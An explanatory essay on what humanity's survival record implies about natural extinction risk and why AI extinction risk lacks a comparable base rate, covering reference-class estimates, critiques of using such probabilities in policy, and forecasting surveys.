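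If mushi is that inaccurate, the test by Deng and colleagues is weaker, because they used mushi to build their mild history. But the new simulations mainly show that FitCoal can find a real bottleneck, whereas the critics had complained that it also finds bottlenecks that never happened.

Fossils have not settled the dispute. Zhou and colleagues point to a gap in the African record, but in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer said that a severe global crisis should have left more of a gap everywhere. According to *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, the period is too long ago for ancient DNA to help. A bottleneck may also have affected only some of our ancestors. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, a model with two ancestral populations fits human genomes better than a model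 with one. In the two-population model, only one population goes through a sharp bottleneck after they separate.

Even if the population crash was real, the bounds would still hold. It would have happened long before the 200,000-year record began, so it matters only for the genus bound, which limits the average risk over two million years. Suppose our ancestors had a 50% chance of dying out during the bottleneck and faced no extinction risk at any other time. The average risk would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, well below the bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. It would reach the bound only if the chance of dying out during the bottleneck were 90%. However, confirmation that our ancestors nearly died out would be a reason to raise the best estimate of natural risk.

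### Risks that have stayed the same or fallen

The bounds apply today only to risks that are no higher than they were for our ancestors. Stellar explosions meet this condition best. They are extremely rare, and Baum found no way that human activity has changed the danger.

The risk from large asteroids has probably fallen. The long-run frequency of impacts by asteroids more than 1 km wide implies a chance of about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 7,000 per century. But astronomers have now worked out the paths of about 95% of these asteroids, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century.

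Baum argues that the past is a poor guide to most other natural risks. Risk depends on the hazard, on exposure (who is in its way) and on vulnerability (how much it harms them). Baum accepts that the hazards have probably stayed about the same over human history, since it would be a strange coincidence if they had grown worse just as civilisation appeared. But human society has changed enormously.

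Climate change may also be altering some of the hazards. Mani and colleagues describe how melting ice could make eruptions more frequent by taking weight off volcanoes. They also cite models in which a repeat of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, would cool the Earth's surface by 15% more than the original did, or by as much as 60% more when the models include the oceans.

### Pandemics, solar storms and false alarms

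Natural pandemics are the hardest case for the bound. For most of human history, a lethal disease might have killed only one isolated group and left no clear archaeological trace. Today the same disease could spread around the world. Manheim made this argument in 2018, concluding that the historical record leaves the risk of very large natural pandemics more uncertain than earlier analyses had assumed. Baum adds that a larger population has more contact with wild animals, and that diseases can also jump to humans on factory farms. Modern medicine and public health reduce the risk, but nobody has established whether they outweigh the factors that increase it.

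ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. They still consider it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of human extinction, and know of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them.

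Expert guesses are also low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate for extinction by a natural pandemic before 2100 was 0.05%. This is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, below the 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bound but above the genus bound. Ord's estimate of 0.01% per century is about 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year and also covers catastrophes that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

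Solar storms have become more dangerous as people have come to depend on electricity, even though the storms themselves haven't changed. In 1859 the Carrington Event, a powerful solar storm, disrupted telegraph systems. Storms of this size occur about once every 100 to 500 years, so *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 400 to 2,000 of them. Almost all did no harm, because there was no electrical equipment to damage. A storm like this could now disrupt power grids, pipelines and satellites. Surviving the earlier storms is therefore no evidence that a modern society would cope, although Baum notes that the existing studies, which concentrate on economic damage, don't suggest that civilisation would collapse.

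Small asteroids are a similar case. Every few years or decades, one explodes with the force of a nuclear weapon. For early humans, the main danger was the blast itself, but now a nuclear power could also mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor led to some kind of military reaction. Solar storms can also cause false alarms. In 1967, one interfered with an American early-warning radar system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

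### How much of the risk is still natural?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already raised some of these problems in 2019, as Baum acknowledges. They mention an asteroid mistaken for a nuclear attack and a disease spread by modern travel. They respond by asking how much modern conditions would have to have increased a natural risk for it to exceed the bound.

Suppose someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Under the strictest test, a natural risk can be at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by more than 14 and would account for at least 93% of it. Under the genus bound, those minimums rise to about 870 and 99.9%. In general, if a risk is more than twice the bound, human activity must account for most of it.

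This defends the paper's main comparison well, since any large risk from a natural disease would count mostly as anthropogenic. But it doesn't limit the total risk from the disease. Nothing in the survival record rules out an increase of 14 times or more, which is not absurd if people once lived in scattered groups that rarely met. Someone deciding how much to spend on disease monitoring needs to know the total risk, however it is classified. This is partly why Baum suggests researchers might abandon the distinction between natural and anthropogenic risk.

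### Extinction and collapse

Baum's criticism combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that natural hazards may now be more likely to cause extinction than they used to be. Baum imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, which might starve after a disaster that earlier humans would have survived. If a hazard has become more dangerous in some such way, the bound no longer applies to it. But this requires separate evidence for each hazard, and Baum does not calculate how much any of the risks have grown.

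The other claim is that researchers should also worry about the collapse of civilisation, because the survivors might never rebuild it. Baum weights collapse by how bad it would be for the long-term future compared with extinction. The weight is 1 if collapse would be as bad as extinction and close to 0 if its long-term effects would be negligible, but Baum does not settle on a value.

This is consistent with the bound, which covers only extinction. Early humans had no civilisation, so they could have survived many disasters that would destroy ours. The closest equivalent bound for civilisation would start the record when civilisation began, about 10,000 years ago. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, that bound would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about 1 in 4,300, which is 20 times weaker than the bound from 200,000 years. Even that bound would hold only if a global economy is no more fragile than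 the first farming societies were.

Eruptions the size of Tambora's show how different the two risks can be. Such eruptions happen once or twice every thousand years, so *Homo sapiens* has probably survived 200 to 400 of them. Mani and colleagues put the chance of another this century at about one in six, and they warn that severe cooling could devastate the regions that grow much of the world's food.

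## Why AI has no comparable base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and forecasters often start from one. Humanity has gone 200,000 years without a natural extinction, which limits how high the base rate could be. But it has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and with widely used AI chatbots for only four, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The same formula, −ln(L)/t, gives much weaker bounds for these short records.

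| Survival record | Years | Rate at L = 0.1 | Yearly chance at L = 0.1 | Yearly chance at L = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012% | 0.0069% |
| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | 81 | 0.028 | 2.8% | 16% |
| AI since ChatGPT | 4 | 0.58 | 44% | 97% |

For AI, the extinction rate μ differs noticeably from the chance of extinction within a year, 1 − e^(−μ), because the two are close only when μ is small.

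Surviving 81 years of nuclear weapons rules out very little. It is still compatible with a yearly extinction risk of 2.8%, which would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. Surviving four years of AI rules out almost nothing. It would take about 2,300 years of survival to bring the upper bound on either risk down to 0.1% a year.

### A risk that keeps changing

Even the 44% figure makes the AI record look more informative than it is. It limits only the average risk over the four years, and AI systems have become far more capable in that time, so surviving the weaker systems is poor evidence that people will survive stronger ones. AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

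If the extinction rate from AI doubles every year, four years of survival limit the chance of extinction only to 71% in the latest year and 91% in the following year. Even an infinitely long record of survival under the same doubling would lower the bound for the latest year only to 68%, because the earlier years would add so little risk. Starting the record in 1956, when AI became a field of research, gives a bound of 3.3% a year, but only if we assume that the programs of the 1950s were as dangerous as today's.

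The nuclear record is more informative in this respect, because humanity has already lived through a period with far more warheads than it has now. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the world's arsenal at more than 70,000 warheads at its peak in the 1980s, compared with about 12,500 in recent years.

### From low natural risk to high human-made risk

A missing upper bound is not evidence that a risk is high. The formula gives 44% a year for anything that appeared four years ago, including a new board game. The argument that human activity now poses the greater danger therefore needs a separate premise:

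1. The natural extinction rate is below 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year.
2. The extinction rate from human activity is above 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year.
3. Human activity is therefore the greater source of extinction risk.

The survival record supports only the premise about natural risk. It helps the argument because human-made risk then has to exceed only about 0.69% per century. But someone who thinks that all human-made risks together total 0.01% per century can accept the survival record and still reject the conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater, but they acknowledge that this judgement "relies far more on speculation".

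The main evidence cited that human-caused extinction risk can exceed the natural bound is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the risk that year would have been between 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, about five to seven times the upper bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ on annual natural extinction risk.

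The 0.1% is an assumption. Extinction would probably require a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years, and scientists disagree about how severe one would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one estimate of more than 5 billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia and another study that predicts much less soot and milder effects. They think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But even if the 0.1% is four times too high, the risk in 1962 would still exceed the bound.

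More seriously, the calculation compares one exceptionally dangerous year with a limit on a long-run average. If the crisis had been the only nuclear danger since 1945, the average risk over the 81 years would be 4 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. That is below even the 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bound, although it is two to three times the best estimate of natural risk from the 2/(5n) formula. Kennedy's odds therefore support the paper's conclusion, but much less strongly than the single-year comparison suggests.

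Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite a 2009 suggestion that human-caused warming has roughly a 1% chance of reaching 20°C, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, to a likely range of 2.5–4°C. At 4°C per doubling, 20°C of warming would take five doublings, or 32 times the starting level of carbon dioxide. Feedbacks such as the loss of cloud cover could add to the warming, but the example is weaker now than it was in 2019.

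The paper contains no estimate for AI. It mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, among the technologies whose risks people should be slow to dismiss. It notes that the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change might also have seemed extremely implausible a century ago. That comparison is a reason to keep an open mind about AI, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

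### Ord's two kinds of estimate

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. An existential catastrophe can be extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so both estimates cover more than extinction.

For natural risk, Ord could use the survival record and the known frequency of hazards such as asteroid impacts. For AI, he started from a common view among experts that AI had about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then judged how likely humanity would be to lose control of its future to such systems. For his overall estimate to be 1 in 10, that chance has to be about 1 in 5.

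The evidence therefore constrains Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk but barely constrains his estimate of the risk from AI, which is a thousand times higher. If natural extinction risk were 1 in 10 per century, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 10⁹¹ chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. No comparable record rules out a risk from AI of 1 in 2, or of 1 in 1,000.

### Looking for comparable cases

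In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the missing base rate from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might be comparable to the arrival of superhuman AI. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The table gives his figures for a 50-year period.

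| Past cases | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that they kill 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
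| Other supposed extinction threats | Chance that they cause extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Even the type of average makes a large difference. The ordinary weighted average across all classes is about 4%. The geometric average, which is less sensitive to very high values, is about 0.03%.

The class of newly dominant species gives the widest range of base rates, because it is unclear which species belong in it. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only comparable case, the base rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also averaged over all eight living species of great ape, including humans. The other seven had caused no extinctions that he knew of, so the rate falls to 6.25%. Across about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%.

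Past inventions seem closer to the survival method, since humanity has survived every one of them. Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. This prior has an average of 50% and works as if half a catastrophe and half a harmless invention had already occurred. After n harmless inventions and no catastrophes, the estimate becomes

0.5 / (n + 1)

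This is the Bayesian estimate that Razzaghi gave for a record without failures, but n is much harder to determine here. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to extinction. His results imply that he counted about 81 inventions, which gives a risk of 0.6%, or nine broader categories, which gives 5%. He also estimated the number of past threats from the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly threaten extinction. This gave about seven threats and a risk of 6.3%.

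The bound from the survival record does not depend on how researchers divide up the time. If they counted 2.4 million months instead of 200,000 years, the bound per month would be a twelfth of the bound per year, and the bound per century would stay the same. But splitting past inventions into smaller groups lowers the estimate for AI, because AI still counts as one invention. The estimate also depends on the prior. With nine categories, a prior that gives equal weight to every probability would raise it from 5% to 9%.

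Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the results only as starting points. He accepts that people can keep countering one reference class with another, but argues that comparing the classes at least shows which one someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, most of his classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%, and the high estimates depend heavily on what humans have done to other species. The comparison can help people understand a disagreement, but it can't show which class is right.

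### Why small failures are a poor guide

Human extinction from an asteroid, like extinction from AI, has never happened, but astronomers can estimate how often a large enough asteroid will hit the Earth. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises. Researchers extend this relation to impacts larger than any they have observed, and separately estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe.

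Freitas-Groff tried something similar with a database of AI incidents going back to 1982. It contained at most a few dozen cases in which AI systems had killed people, or fewer than ten by a more reasonable count. He concluded that there was no real way to fit a curve to so little data. His attempt gave a higher risk of AI killing 8 billion people for a single year than for all AI companies since 1982, which he attributed to a fluke of the fitting.

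Estimates of extinction risk extrapolated from small AI incidents are unstable. Suppose that AI incidents killing at least ten people happen once a year, and that the frequency of incidents is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Incidents that killed 8 billion people would then happen about once every 800 million years. If the frequency instead fell with the square root of the number of deaths, they would happen about once every 28,000 years. A handful of small incidents is too little data to distinguish reliably between the two curves.

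More data would solve only part of the problem. A large asteroid does damage in much the same way as a smaller one, but an AI system escaping human control would differ in more than scale from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. People also respond to accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Small AI failures could therefore make a large one less likely, which small asteroid impacts cannot do on their own.

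### Should governments use a number anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class is close enough to AI-caused extinction to support a probability. They accept that choosing comparable cases always involves judgement, so AI differs from other risks in degree. Using different data on past drivers might change an insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident by 20%. But extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Freitas-Groff's results fit this criticism well, since his highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 1,700.

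Forecasters without a base rate or a reliable theory can appeal to their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better, the two would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, or around a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance could therefore still have an excellent record.

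They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, burdens people and owes them a better justification than a forecaster's guess. They don't object to such forecasts in academic research, and think companies may find them helpful.

Defenders of forecasting reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. People can also use numbers to show what would change their minds. For example, a sceptic might see a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid, and would raise their estimate of extinction risk tenfold if it happened. Someone more worried might already put the chance of the attack at 80% and barely change their view if it happened. Both learn something from whether the attack happens. This is a good reason to write probabilities down,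 but it doesn't make them accurate enough to justify a costly law. The lack of a base rate also doesn't justify a policy that treats the risk as zero, because no base rate supports that estimate either.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how society adapts to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they called AI "normal", a label they also give to transformative technologies such as electricity, and contrasted this with seeing it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they want society's resilience to become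 central to managing AI risks. Governments can judge many measures to build resilience without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

### Forecasts and their record so far

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) tried to change one another's minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25% to 12%.

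*What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the first results, from 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The experts' better forecast here is little reason to trust them more about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

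Todd found a similar pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

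These mistakes matter for extinction risk only if faster progress makes AI more dangerous, and many forecasters think it does. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, at some point before 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. By their own reasoning, experts who gave too little weight to rapid progress would have set their overall risk estimates too low. The fivefold difference is still a judgement, since nobody has observed either outcome.

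The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked AI models similar questions (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The table shows the models' median forecasts beside the human ones.

| Forecasters | Year | Outcome | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | – | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | – | 3% |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 1% | 2% |
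| Experts, no assumed pace | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2022 and 2026 rows do not show a trend because they measure different outcomes, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could leave billions of survivors. Estimates are much higher for less severe outcomes. The median expert in the 2026 panel estimated a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted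 as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The answers also depend on how the question is phrased. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or something equally bad under one wording, and 51% did under another.

The AI models gave higher probabilities than the human experts, but their own forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. However, a benchmark can score only forecasts of events whose outcomes people live to see.
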